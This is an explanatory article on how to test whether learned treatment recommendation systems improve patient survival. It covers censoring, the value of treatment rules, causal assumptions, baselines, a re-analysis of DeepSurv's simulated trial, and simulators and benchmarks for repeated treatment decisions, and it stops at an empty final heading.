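# Testing whether a learned treatment recommendation improves survival

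## Survival, treatment rules and the assumptions behind a comparison

A treatment recommendation system takes a patient's data, such as age, test results and earlier illnesses, and suggests a treatment. Some systems apply a short list of published criteria. Others are machine-learning models that researchers fit to the records of earlier patients. Developers of the learned systems often report that patients would live longer if doctors followed the advice. This claim is hard to test because each record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. It lacks the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to that patient under a different treatment.

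Researchers have four main ways to deal with the problem. They can run the system on simulated patients, for whom the programmer has specified the outcome under every treatment, apply it to the records of patients whom doctors treated without it, apply it to data from a finished randomised trial, or use it in the care of new patients and count deaths. Each compares average survival under the system's advice with average survival under another way of treating the same people, so each needs a measure of survival and a definition of when one way of treating is better than another. Most also need assumptions about the missing outcomes.

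### Survival data

Survival time runs from a fixed starting point, such as diagnosis or the start of treatment, to death. Researchers apply the same methods to other events, so "survival" in a cancer paper may mean time without a relapse. Studies usually end while some patients are still alive, and other patients move away or stop attending before then. Researchers know only a minimum survival time for both groups, which statisticians call censoring. If T is a patient's survival time and C is the time at which follow-up would stop, the dataset contains the smaller of T and C, with a flag for which one it was.

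The survival estimate depends on how an analyst handles the censored patients. Suppose ten patients start treatment together. One dies in month 3, two move away in month 5, one dies in month 8 and the other six reach the end of the year. Counting the two who left as dead gives a one-year survival of 60%, leaving them out gives 75%, and counting them as alive gives 80%. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each patient for as long as the study followed them. Nine of the ten patients survived past the first death, in month 3. Seven were still under observation just before the second death, in month 8, and six of them survived past it. Multiplying 9/10 by 6/7 gives 77%. In general, if nⱼ patients are under observation just before the j-th death time and dⱼ of them die then, the estimate is S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ).

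These estimates, plotted against time, form the survival curve, S(t) = P(T > t), which steps down at each death. Median survival is the time at which the curve reaches 50%. Researchers usually prefer it to the mean, which a few very long survivors can pull upwards. The right-hand end of the curve is unreliable because it is based on few patients.

The hazard, h(t), is the rate at which patients who have lived to time t die at that moment. A hazard ratio divides the hazard under one treatment by the hazard under another, so a ratio of 0.75 means that treated patients die at three quarters of the rate of the controls. Researchers use the log-rank test to check whether two survival curves differ by more than chance. At every death, the analyst calculates each group's expected deaths if treatment made no difference, based on how many patients in each group were still under observation. The analyst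 then compares the total expected deaths in each group with the deaths that occurred.

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes a trial that randomised 164 lung cancer patients, after surgery, to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy with chemotherapy. The event was relapse, including death from lung cancer. Median time to relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with the combination. The combination group had 54 relapses, compared with 70.6 expected if the treatments did not differ, and the radiotherapy group had 70, compared with 53.4 expected. If the treatments did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about three trials in a thousand. Dividing the combination group's ratio of observed to expected relapses by the radiotherapy group's, (54/70.6) ÷ (70/53.4), gives a hazard ratio of 0.58.

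A single hazard ratio makes sense only if the ratio stays roughly constant throughout follow-up, a condition known as proportional hazards. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, give surgery as a counterexample. An operation can kill some patients early and lengthen the lives of the rest, so the hazard ratio starts above 1 and later drops below it, and the overall figure depends on how long the trial ran. They propose using the restricted mean survival time instead, which is the average time lived up to a chosen horizon L, or E[min(T, L)], where T is the survival time. For three patients who die after 1, 3 and 8 years, with a horizon of five years, it is (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3 years. It equals the area under the survival curve from 0 to L, is measured in years, and does not require proportional hazards. It changes with L, so researchers should choose the horizon before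 they look at the results.

### A treatment rule and its value

A treatment rule is a function d that takes a patient's data x and returns a treatment d(x). When the choice is whether to give a single treatment, d(x) is 1 for "treat" and 0 for "do not treat". Most clinical guidelines are treatment rules, as Grolleau, Petit and Porcher (2022) point out in *A comprehensive framework for the evaluation of individual treatment rules*. Constant rules, which give everyone the same treatment, also fit the definition.

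Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The value of a rule is the average outcome if doctors treated everyone in the population as the rule recommends:

V(d) = E[Y(d(X))]

Here Y(d(X)) is Y(1) for the patients whom the rule would treat and Y(0) for the rest. If Y is 1 for patients alive at a fixed date and 0 for the others, V(d) is a survival rate. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, define the value both as the probability of living past a time t and as the restricted mean survival time. The choice of outcome can change which rule ranks higher. For example, a rule that sends few patients to surgery may have a higher survival rate at three months than a rule that sends many, but a lower one at five years.

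In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half severe and half mild. Doctors gave a drug to some and not to others. One year later the hospital has traced every patient, so there is no censoring.

| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Alive at one year | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Severe | No drug | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild | Drug | 100 | 95 | 95% |
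| Mild | No drug | 400 | 360 | 90% |

Suppose only severity affected both who got the drug and who lived. We can then use the survival rate of the 100 untreated severe patients as the rate the 400 treated severe patients would have had without the drug, and do the same in every other row. Under this assumption, the drug raises one-year survival by 10 percentage points in severe cases and by 5 in mild ones, and we can calculate the true value of each rule.

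| Rule | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all | ½ × 60% + ½ × 95% | 77.5% |
| Treat only severe | ½ × 60% + ½ × 90% | 75% |
| Current practice | 745 alive out of 1,000 | 74.5% |
| Treat only mild | ½ × 50% + ½ × 95% | 72.5% |
| Treat none | ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% | 70% |

Grolleau, Petit and Porcher also derive a formula for the gain from following a rule instead of current practice, E[{d(X) − e(X)} τ(X)], where e(x) is the share of patients of type x whom doctors already treat and τ(x) is the average effect of treatment on such patients. Doctors at the invented hospital already treat 80% of severe patients, so "treat all" gives the drug to the other 20%, a gain of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Among mild patients it gives the drug to another 80%, a gain of 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The average gain is 3 points, which is the difference between 77.5% survival under "treat all" and 74.5% under current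 practice.

A rule can therefore improve or worsen survival only where it departs from what doctors already do. Because many rules resemble usual care, Grolleau and colleagues expect their effects to be small and trials of them to need very many patients, which they give as one reason such trials are rare. The effect shrinks further if doctors follow the rule for only some patients. If they followed "treat all" for a random half of patients and usual care for the rest, the gain would be 1.5 points.

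### Prediction, treatment effect and value

Many learned rules use a model to predict each patient's risk under each treatment, then recommend the treatment with the lower risk, as in Katzman, Shaham and colleagues' *DeepSurv* (2018). A paper on such a system may report how well the model predicts death, how large a treatment effect it estimates, or how well patients would survive if treated according to its rule. A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the others.

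The usual measure of prediction is the C-index. It is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first, counting only pairs in which researchers know who that was. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model that predicts every survival time to be twice its true length still scores 1. In *Position*, a paper against overuse of the C-index, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers and found that about 72% relied on measures that did not fit the papers' own stated aims.

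Even a measure that suits prediction does not determine the value of a treatment rule. At the invented hospital, a model that ranks patients by severity alone has a C-index of 0.72, calculated by comparing each patient who died with each who lived and counting ties as half. One doctor might use the model's score to treat only the severe patients, because they are in most danger. Another might treat only the mild ones, believing that the severe patients are past helping. The C-index is the same in both cases, but the first rule has a value of 75% and the second 72.5%. Giving everyone the drug has a higher value than either.

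van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, describe how this could go wrong in practice. Imagine a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with advanced lung cancer whose tumours grow fast. A clinician who sees the forecast might withhold palliative radiotherapy as pointless. Fast-growing tumours are in fact more susceptible to radiotherapy, so the decision takes treatment away from the patients who would gain most from it. They die sooner, much as the model forecast, and a study that followed them would find the model still accurate. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the model describes what happens under existing treatment decisions and the clinician has just changed them.

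A treatment effect is a difference between two potential outcomes, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], and has its own measures of accuracy. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) describes one, the C-for-benefit, which forms matched pairs of patients and checks whether the pairs with larger observed benefit also had larger predicted benefit. This is much closer to what matters for recommending treatment, but it still measures ranking. Suppose a model correctly ranks severe patients above mild ones for benefit but estimates the effect in mild patients as −1 point instead of +5. Its recommendations would deny mild patients the drug and lose 2.5 points of survival compared with "treat all". A model that estimated the effects as +30 and +1 would be badly wrong about both groups but would still lead to the best available rule.

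For this reason Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, ask whether a recommender would improve average outcomes over current practice, which is a question about V(d). The recommender does not have to estimate every patient's treatment effect correctly.

### What a comparison has to assume

The value of "treat all" at the invented hospital came from the counts and the assumption that severity was the only confounder. Real comparisons need four assumptions. Let A be the treatment a patient received, X the patient's recorded data, and T(a) the survival time the patient would have had under treatment a. The symbols below follow *Finite sample performance of optimal treatment rule estimators with right-censored outcomes* (2024).

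Consistency, T = A·T(1) + (1 − A)·T(0), means that a patient's recorded survival time is the one they would have under the recorded treatment. It fails when one label covers different treatments. Gutman and colleagues studied diuretic doses in heart-failure patients with kidney injury, and their "increase" option covered both raising the dose and keeping it the same. They acknowledge that this breaks the assumption but defend the grouping by arguing that the two choices share a clinical intent. Consistency can also fail when a record shows an order instead of the treatment the patient received, as Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. A related condition is that one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, as it would with a contagious disease or a scarce drug. Researchers can examine these conditions, mostly by finding out how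 a hospital works and how its staff fill in records.

No unmeasured confounding, or A ⊥ {T(0), T(1)} | X, means that among patients with the same recorded data, who got the treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. In the invented hospital, 335 of the 500 treated patients survived (67%), compared with 410 of the 500 untreated patients (82%). Anyone who ignored severity would conclude that the drug reduces survival. Comparing patients of the same severity corrects this error, provided severity is recorded and no other factor influences both treatment and survival.

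No dataset can confirm that it records every factor that affected both treatment and survival. Suppose doctors also judged frailty at the bedside but never wrote it down, and the drug does nothing for severe patients, so that 80% of the robust ones and 40% of the frail ones survive with or without it. If doctors gave the drug to 200 robust and 200 frail patients, 160 + 80 = 240 would live. If the untreated were 25 robust and 75 frail, 20 + 30 = 50 would live. Those are the counts in the table. No analysis of the table can distinguish this hospital from one where the drug saves one severe patient in ten, even with a million more patients. Researchers can only ask clinicians what drives their decisions, record as much of it as possible, and calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. Gutman and colleagues consulted clinicians over several months and ended up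 with about 200 variables.

Data are more useful for checking overlap, the condition that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment, or 0 < P(A = 1 | X) < 1. Researchers estimate P(A = 1 | X), called the propensity score, and look for patients whose score is close to 0 or 1. Gutman and colleagues kept patients with scores between 0.21 and 0.9, which covered 461 of the 530 hospital stays in their test data, and made no recommendation for the others. The check is imperfect because hardly any two patients are alike across 200 variables, and because the score is itself the output of a model.

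Overlap matters only for the treatments that a rule recommends. To evaluate "treat all", an analyst needs treated patients of every kind but does not need untreated ones. If the hospital had given the drug to all 500 severe patients, its records could still support an estimate for "treat all" but not for "treat none". Clear guidelines tend to produce this situation because doctors who follow them give the same treatment to all patients of the same kind.

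The last assumption is uninformative censoring, C ⊥ T(a) | X, A. Patients who leave a study must be as likely to die afterwards as similar patients on the same treatment who stay. Clark and colleagues give the standard violations, in which patients withdraw because a drug is toxic or because they are getting worse. Researchers can count the patients who left and check whether age or severity predicts leaving, but they cannot see whether those patients died sooner. Lillelund and colleagues point out that the relationship between death and censoring cannot in general be determined from the observed data.

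Censoring requires a correction even when it is unrelated to survival. Kubota and colleagues prove that treating the end of follow-up as the time of death underestimates a rule's value. If 80% of patients survive past a date and a quarter would leave the study before it for unrelated reasons, the uncorrected estimate is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%.

A randomised trial assigns A by chance, which ensures overlap and rules out confounding at the start, but patients can still drop out.

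### Repeated decisions

The hospital's doctors made one treatment decision per patient, but in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs repeatedly. A set of rules for such a sequence of decisions is called a dynamic treatment regime. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) defines a regime over T stages as d = (d₁, …, d_T), where d_t takes everything recorded up to stage t, including earlier treatments, and returns the next treatment. The regime's value is the average outcome when doctors follow it at every stage.

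The assumptions must also hold at every stage, and confounding becomes harder to handle. For example, a patient's blood pressure at noon is partly a result of the morning dose and is also the reason for the afternoon dose. Ignoring it leaves the comparison of afternoon doses confounded, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way removes part of the morning dose's effect.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, such as a patient's successive treatments. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) defines its terms for sepsis. The state is a summary of the patient's condition and history, the action is the treatment chosen next, and the reward is a number for how desirable the immediate result is. A policy is a treatment rule that maps the history to the next action, and its value is the expected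 total reward from following it. The behaviour policy is the one the clinicians followed. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from patients treated under another.

The definition of the reward matters when a paper claims that a learned policy prolongs life. Developers may build the reward from laboratory values or length of stay, and Zhao warns that rewarding short stays can favour sending patients home too early. A policy can then have a high value, meaning that it collects a lot of reward, without helping more patients survive.

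### The baselines a rule should face

A value of 75% is good or bad only relative to the alternatives. Current practice is the natural first comparison and the easiest, because the average outcome in the records estimates its value directly. Apart from censoring, this estimate involves no missing outcomes.

The next comparators are treating everyone and treating no one, and omitting them can make a mediocre rule look good. Suppose a learned system at the invented hospital recommends the drug only for severe patients. It beats current practice by half a point, and a paper reporting only that comparison would count it a success. But it does 2.5 points worse than treating everyone, so more patients die under the personalised rule than if all of them received the drug.

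*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) compares treatment rules in simulated prostate cancer. A learned policy kept patients free of progression for 50.35 months on average, against 29.58 months for AT50, a clinical rule that pauses and restarts treatment, and 15.81 for continuous treatment. When the researchers counted tumour growth as progression only if it occurred during treatment, a rule that withheld treatment whenever permitted reached 53.79 months, the same as the policy trained under that definition. A test using that definition could not have shown any benefit from adapting treatment to the patient.

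Comparing a rule with one that treats the same share of patients at random separates the effect of choosing whom to treat from the effect of how many are treated. A rule that treats a share κ of patients at random has value κE[Y(1)] + (1 − κ)E[Y(0)], the form used in *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing* (2026). The hospital's doctors treated half of their patients and reached 74.5%, while treating a random half would give 73.75%, so their choice of patients added 0.75 percentage points. A rule can also do worse than random. "Treat only mild" has a value of 72.5%, so *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) is too generous to learned rules when it calls a random rule a lower bound on performance.

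Where a treatment guideline exists, it belongs on the list of comparisons, because a hospital could adopt it without new software. If the guideline for the invented disease reserved the drug for severe cases, survival under it would be 75%. Gutman and colleagues add a similar comparison, a rule that gives each patient whatever doctors usually give to similar patients. At the hospital, this rule also treats severe cases and not mild ones, and survival under it is half a percentage point higher than under the doctors' own choices because it removes the variation in their decisions. A learned rule that cannot beat it offers no improvement over what most doctors already do.

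## Testing a treatment rule on simulated patients

In a simulation, the researcher knows how long each patient would survive with and without the treatment, because the program that generates the patient also generates both survival times. The learning algorithm sees only one of them, as it would in hospital records. To test the learned rule, the researcher looks up how long each new simulated patient would survive under the rule's recommendation and averages the results. That average is the rule's true value, and calculating it requires no assumptions about confounding, overlap or censoring.

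The researcher can also work out the best possible rule, d*, which gives each kind of patient the treatment with the better expected outcome. Machine-learning researchers call the difference in value between d* and another rule d, V(d*) − V(d), the regret of d. At the invented hospital, d* is "treat all", with a value of 77.5%, so "treat only severe" has a regret of 2.5 percentage points and current practice has a regret of 3. These figures assume that severity was the only confounder, which a researcher simulating the hospital could ensure by programming it that way.

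### DeepSurv's simulated trial

The developers of DeepSurv, the 2018 system that recommends whichever treatment carries the lower predicted risk, tested it on simulated patients. DeepSurv extends the Cox model, the standard regression method for survival data, which gives a patient with data x the hazard

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(h(x))

All patients share the baseline hazard λ₀(t), and each patient's log-risk h(x) scales it up or down. In an ordinary Cox model, h(x) is a weighted sum of the patient's measurements. Katzman and colleagues replaced the sum with the output of a neural network, so risk can, for example, be high for middle values of a measurement and low at both ends.

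For each death, the training procedure adds up the risk scores, exp(h(x)), of all patients still under observation and calculates the share that belonged to the patient who died. If three patients with scores of 4, 2 and 2 remain and the one with a score of 4 dies, the share is one half. Training adjusts the network to make the product of these shares as large as possible. The baseline hazard cancels out of every share, so the network learns which patients are at higher risk but not when they will die.

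The treatment is one of the network's inputs. To get a recommendation, the researchers run a patient through the network twice, labelled first with treatment i and then with treatment j, and subtract:

rec(x) = hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x)

If the result is positive, treatment i has the higher risk, so the system recommends j. For example, if the log-risk is 0.7 with a drug and 0.2 without it, the difference is 0.5. The drug therefore multiplies the hazard by exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, and the system recommends against it.

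For the simulated trial, the program gave each patient ten measurements, drawn evenly from the range −1 to 1. Only two of them, x₀ and x₁, had any bearing on survival, and the network had to learn to ignore the other eight. A coin flip decided who got the treatment. The program then drew a survival time u from an exponential distribution, the distribution of waiting times when the hazard never changes, with a mean of 5 months. Untreated patients lived for u months. For treated patients the program divided u by exp(h₁(x)), where

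h₁(x) = ln(10) × exp(−(x₀² + x₁²) / (2 × 0.5²))

This function is Gaussian and peaks where x₀ and x₁ are both zero. Last, the program censored everyone still alive at a cut-off date. An appendix puts this date at the point where 90% of patients have died, but the main text gives 50% for the simulated data. The researchers trained the network on 4,000 simulated patients, tuned it on another 1,000 and tested it on 1,000 more.

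DeepSurv had a C-index of 0.575 on the test patients, compared with 0.550 for a random survival forest, a method that averages many decision trees, and 0.517 for an ordinary Cox model. Katzman and colleagues then split the test patients by whether their randomly assigned treatment matched DeepSurv's recommendation. Median survival was 3.334 months among matched patients and 2.867 among unmatched ones, and a log-rank test found that this difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Patients whose treatment matched the forest's recommendation had a shorter median survival than those whose treatment did not, at 3.270 months versus 3.334, but the difference was too small to mean much. The researchers concluded that DeepSurv was the better recommender, then made the same comparison in breast cancer data.

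A coin flip assigned the treatment, so every patient had the same chance of being matched, whatever their measurements. The matched patients are therefore a random half of the population, treated as the rule recommends, and their median survival is a fair estimate of the median if everyone followed the rule. Likewise, the unmatched patients' median estimates what would happen if everyone did the opposite. The gap of 0.47 months is the difference between following DeepSurv's recommendations and doing the opposite, which no doctor is proposing.

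### DeepSurv against constant rules

The paper does not compare DeepSurv with treating everyone or treating no one, but its formulas allow the comparison. Both factors in h₁(x) are positive, so treatment never lowers the log-risk. It multiplies the hazard by 10 at the top of the hill, by about 4 at x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0, and by 1.04 in the corners. No patient gains from treatment, so the best rule is to treat nobody. Untreated survival times have a mean of 5 months, which gives a median of 5 × ln 2, or 3.47 months. With about 500 matched patients, the sampling error of the median is roughly 0.2 months. DeepSurv's median of 3.334 months is therefore no better than treating nobody.

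The published results do not fit the printed formulas, however. The formulas imply a median survival of about 1.5 months for treated patients and about 2.3 months for all patients. The test set consists of patients whose treatment matched the recommendation and patients whose treatment did not, so if one group's median is above 2.3 months, the other's should be below it. Both of DeepSurv's medians are above 2.8 months. The C-indexes also seem inconsistent with the formulas. On data that followed them, a model using only treatment status would score about 0.59, but DeepSurv scored 0.575, and the Cox model, which included treatment status, scored 0.517.

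One possible explanation is that the program subtracted the average log-risk, about 0.82, from h₁(x) before using it, a step the paper does not describe. Treatment would then help the patients far from the centre of the hill, about 60% of the total, and harm the rest. The table gives approximate median survival in months for both versions.

| Rule | Formulas as printed | Average log-risk subtracted |
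|---|---|---|
| Treat none | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Treat all | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Best possible rule | 3.5 | 4.4 |

If the program did subtract the average, choosing the right patients could have gained a full month, and DeepSurv's 3.334 months included none of that gain. Katzman and colleagues' preprint of the same paper has the same formulas but reports 4.069 months for matched patients and 2.827 for unmatched, which would be most of the available gain. Each version takes its medians from a single simulated test set, so it is hard to tell which result is typical. Running the whole simulation a few hundred times would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

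Katzman and colleagues left the ordinary Cox model out of their comparison of recommendations. With treatment entered as a single term, its recommender function is β₀(i − j), where β₀ is the weight on treatment. This is the same for every patient, so the model recommends the same option to everyone. They argued that testing it would therefore only compare the treatment group with the control group. But a personalised rule has to outperform a constant one. Under the formulas as printed, a Cox model that had learned that the treatment raises risk would have recommended against it for everyone, and no other rule could have done better.

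### Measuring the value directly

Because the program draws u for every patient, it can calculate each patient's survival time with and without treatment, so the simulation did not need matched and unmatched groups. For three patients who each have u = 5, the printed formulas imply that treatment cuts survival from 5 months to half a month at the centre of the hill, to about 1.2 months at x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0, and to 4.8 months in a corner. To get the true value of DeepSurv's rule, the researchers could have averaged the test patients' survival times under the treatment it recommended. The same code would have given the values of "treat all", "treat none" and the best rule. With a million simulated patients instead of 1,000, sampling error would almost disappear. The researchers could also have mapped where the network's advice was wrong and how many months of survival patients lost from each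 mistake.

Katzman and colleagues checked predictions against the known truth. In a simulation without treatment, where the true log-risk was x₀ + 2x₁, DeepSurv and the Cox model ranked patients about equally well, with C-indices of 0.778 and 0.779. Measured against the true log-risk, however, DeepSurv's mean squared error was 0.19 and the Cox model's was 20.5. The Cox model's large error is odd, because a weighted sum is the correct form for those data. It probably comes from how the software scaled or shifted the model's output. On real patients, whose true risk is unknown, only the C-index would have been available, and the two models would have looked the same.

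### Real patients with invented outcomes

Each simulated patient in DeepSurv is described by ten unrelated numbers. In real patients, age, kidney function and blood pressure vary together, and doctors do not assign treatment at random. Semi-synthetic data keep this structure by combining real patients' characteristics, and often the treatments they received, with simulated outcomes.

Gutman and colleagues recommend such a simulation before anyone tries to learn a rule from a hospital's records. They propose inventing both potential outcomes for every patient in several ways, for example with linear formulas and with decision trees. The invented outcomes should have the same scale as the real ones and a similar spread, and the treatment effects should be clinically plausible. The researcher should also be able to control how far current practice falls short of the best rule. The researcher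 then runs the whole procedure on the invented data, from estimating treatment effects to estimating the value of the learned rule. Using the known potential outcomes, the researcher checks whether the estimated value is close to the true one, whether the learned rule beats current practice, and how near it comes to the best rule.

Such a test is mainly useful for finding out whether there are enough patients. Suppose a researcher keeps the severity and treatment of all 1,000 patients at the invented hospital and repeatedly draws new outcomes from the survival rates in the table. In each simulated hospital, a simple algorithm compares the survival of treated and untreated patients of the same severity and recommends whichever option did better. The right answer is always "treat all", but by chance the algorithm arrives at a different rule in roughly 7% of the simulated hospitals. With 250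 patients in the same proportions, it does so in about 30%. So with only 250 patients, even a perfect record of severity leaves a sizeable risk of recommending the wrong treatment to half of them.

The simulated outcomes depend only on data the researcher has, so the test avoids hidden confounders, one of the main difficulties of real records, unless the researcher adds one on purpose. Gutman and colleagues therefore describe the conditions as relatively favourable. If a method cannot find a good rule here, there is little reason to try it on the real outcomes. Success means the sample is probably large enough, but in the real data doctors may still have based treatment decisions on something nobody recorded.

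### Benchmarks for treatment effects on survival

Most papers that propose a method for estimating treatment effects on survival test it on a simulation written for that paper, which makes their results hard to compare. *SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tests 53 methods on the same 40 synthetic datasets and reports further tests on ten semi-synthetic datasets and two real ones. Each method estimated how much restricted mean survival time each patient would gain from treatment, and was scored on the typical size of its error.

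The synthetic datasets break the assumptions one or two at a time. Two of the eight set-ups are randomised trials, which treat 50% or 5% of patients. In the other six, treatment depends on the patient's data. One of these records every confounder, one omits a confounder, and one includes kinds of patients who always get the same treatment. The remaining three repeat those three with informative censoring. The researchers combined each set-up with five ways of generating survival times. Some of these violate DeepSurv's assumption of proportional hazards, and censoring ranges from under 30% of patients to over 70%.

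The best average rank, 5.17 out of 53, went to a DeepSurv model that takes the treatment as one of its inputs, the design Katzman and colleagues used in 2018. When few patients were censored, double machine learning tended to do better. This method fills in survival times for the censored patients, removes from both treatment and outcome whatever the patient's data predict, and then relates what remains of the outcome to what remains of the treatment. In the trials that treated 5% of patients, methods that fit one survival model to the treated and another to the untreated ranked last, since only about 250 of the 5,000 training patients had received the treatment. Methods built on survival models outperformed the others as censoring rose, but in one of the two most heavily censored scenarios almost every method got even the average effect wrong.

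Rankings like these only compare methods with each other, so even the top-ranked method may perform poorly. Every method's errors grew under informative censoring. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that each assumption either holds or fails in their simulations, whereas it may hold partly in real hospitals, and that they cover only a single yes-or-no treatment decision.

The ranking of the methods changed again on more realistic data. With covariates from an HIV trial, double machine learning had the smallest error, and the group of methods that includes the DeepSurv design came ninth of eleven. With covariates from intensive-care records, all eleven groups had errors between 7.9 and 8.0, so the choice of method hardly mattered. One of the real datasets covers 11,400 pairs of twins and counts the heavier twin as treated. Each twin's outcome is used as the other's missing outcome,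 so outcomes are known under both "treatments". On this dataset, double machine learning did worst, and the best methods were off by about 7 days on a 30-day horizon.

The benchmark scores errors in the estimated treatment effect, not the quality of the resulting recommendations. A method can estimate effects badly and still recommend the right treatment, as the hospital model did when it estimated the drug's effects at +30 and +1 points. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have both potential survival times for each synthetic patient, so they could also report the value of each method's treatment rule, and of "treat all" and "treat none", without generating new data.

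### Simulators for repeated decisions

When doctors adjust treatment repeatedly, the simulator has to produce the patient's next state after every decision. Some simulators use hand-written rules. Michael Oberst and David Sontag wrote one for sepsis in which a few vital signs respond to antibiotics, ventilation and blood-pressure drugs, and other groups have reused it. Its rules are simple, but they make it possible to calculate the true value of any policy.

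Simulated patients are useful for testing evaluation methods as well as policies. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, generated 50 datasets from a sepsis simulator, each with 1,000 simulated patients. The simulated doctors followed the best policy but picked a treatment at random a tenth of the time. The researchers then used these records to estimate the values of a range of other policies, with a standard method that gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. The estimated ranking of the policies had a correlation of only 0.596 with the true ranking. The weights were so uneven that the 1,000 patients carried only as much information as about 77 equally weighted ones.

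Tang and Wiens tested whether clinicians could help by predicting the outcomes of treatments that patients did not get. With a prediction for every such treatment, the correlation rose to 0.995. The predictions came from the simulator, however, so this figure applies to a clinician who is always right on average. When the predictions assumed that patients would then receive usual care instead of the policy under evaluation, the correlation was still 0.961.

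Other simulators are built from patient records, such as *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), a benchmark for reinforcement learning algorithms that uses real intensive-care data. Such a simulator is closer to real patients than a hand-written one, but it can reproduce the confounding in the records. In a simulator built from the invented hospital's records without severity, the drug would reduce survival and the best rule would be "treat none", which is the worst rule at the hospital itself.

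Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) instead invented the diseases in *EpiCare*. Each disease has several hidden states with overlapping symptoms, and the simulated doctor sees only the symptoms. The hidden state determines which of the 16 treatments work. An episode ends when the patient goes into remission or runs out of time. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward as +64 for remission and −64 for an adverse event, with 1 to 4 subtracted for treatment. A random seed determines the details of each disease, and Hargrave and colleagues used eight seeds to get eight unrelated diseases.

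The study compares its learned policy with three baselines. The first picks treatments at random. The second, called "standard of care", imitates a clinician who knows how well each treatment works on average but cannot identify the patient's hidden state. This clinician updates their view as the patient responds and avoids any treatment that would worsen an already severe symptom. The third, called the "oracle", has access to the hidden state and picks the treatment with the best immediate result. Because the oracle does not plan ahead, it may still do slightly worse than the best possible policy.

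The researchers trained each algorithm on 131,072 episodes per disease from a simulated randomised trial, then let it treat 1,000 new simulated patients. Four of the algorithms beat the standard of care on average reward. The best was conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for treatments that are rare in the data. The deep Q-network, an older algorithm without that caution, collected more reward than implicit Q-learning, another cautious algorithm, but caused more adverse events. Average reward alone would not have shown that difference. With the smaller datasets typical of current healthcare, the advantage over the standard of care did not appear to hold.

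Hargrave and colleagues also used the trial data to estimate each policy's value with five common off-policy evaluation methods, and compared the estimates with the policies' actual performance. Four methods reweight past patients, and the fifth uses a model of outcomes. Several performed too poorly to be useful, and Hargrave and colleagues concluded that medical researchers could not trust these methods to predict a policy's performance. Confounding cannot explain the failure, because treatments were randomly assigned.

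Other simulators model the effects of drugs on the body. The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, tracks glucose and insulin in people with type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-control algorithms. Few simulators have such acceptance. This one has it partly because its outcome is a glucose level instead of death, and researchers can measure glucose every few minutes to check the model against real patients. *DTR-Bench* (2024) combines four simulated tasks, which Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, lists as chemotherapy, combined radiotherapy and chemotherapy, sepsis and glucose control. Common reinforcement learning algorithms gave inconsistent results when the platform added noise, missing measurements and differences in how patients respond to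 drugs.

Luo also tested large language models on simulated diabetes. When the prompt included clinical knowledge, these models sometimes matched or beat small reinforcement learning models trained on the task. The language models also confused units and recommended unsafe doses, but nobody was harmed because the patients were simulated.

Recent papers use simulators mainly to test methods alongside real records. *Treatment Stitching* reports results on both EpiCare and intensive-care sepsis data. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) averages its results over eight EpiCare diseases and notes that the simulator does not replace clinical validation. Its training data came from the standard-of-care policy, whereas Hargrave and colleagues used a simulated randomised trial, so their scores are not directly comparable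 even though both use EpiCare.

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) criticise EpiCare, ICU-Sepsis and DTR-Bench for moving forward in fixed steps, when clinicians measure and treat at irregular intervals. In a fixed-step simulator, a dose has the same effect whether the next check is one hour away or six. MedGym can predict a patient's state after any length of time. It combines simple equations for the body's response with a neural network that corrects them using intensive-care records, and it has separate models for individual patients. In its sepsis and low-blood-pressure tasks, both the timing of treatment and the degree of personalisation materially affected results. Its sepsis reward is based on an organ-failure score, with a penalty for using blood-pressure drugs, so a good result there does not directly show longer survival. Each individual model also learns from one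 patient's record alone, which contains no information about doses the patient never received. For those doses, it relies on the equations and the network's extrapolation.

### Who chooses the truth

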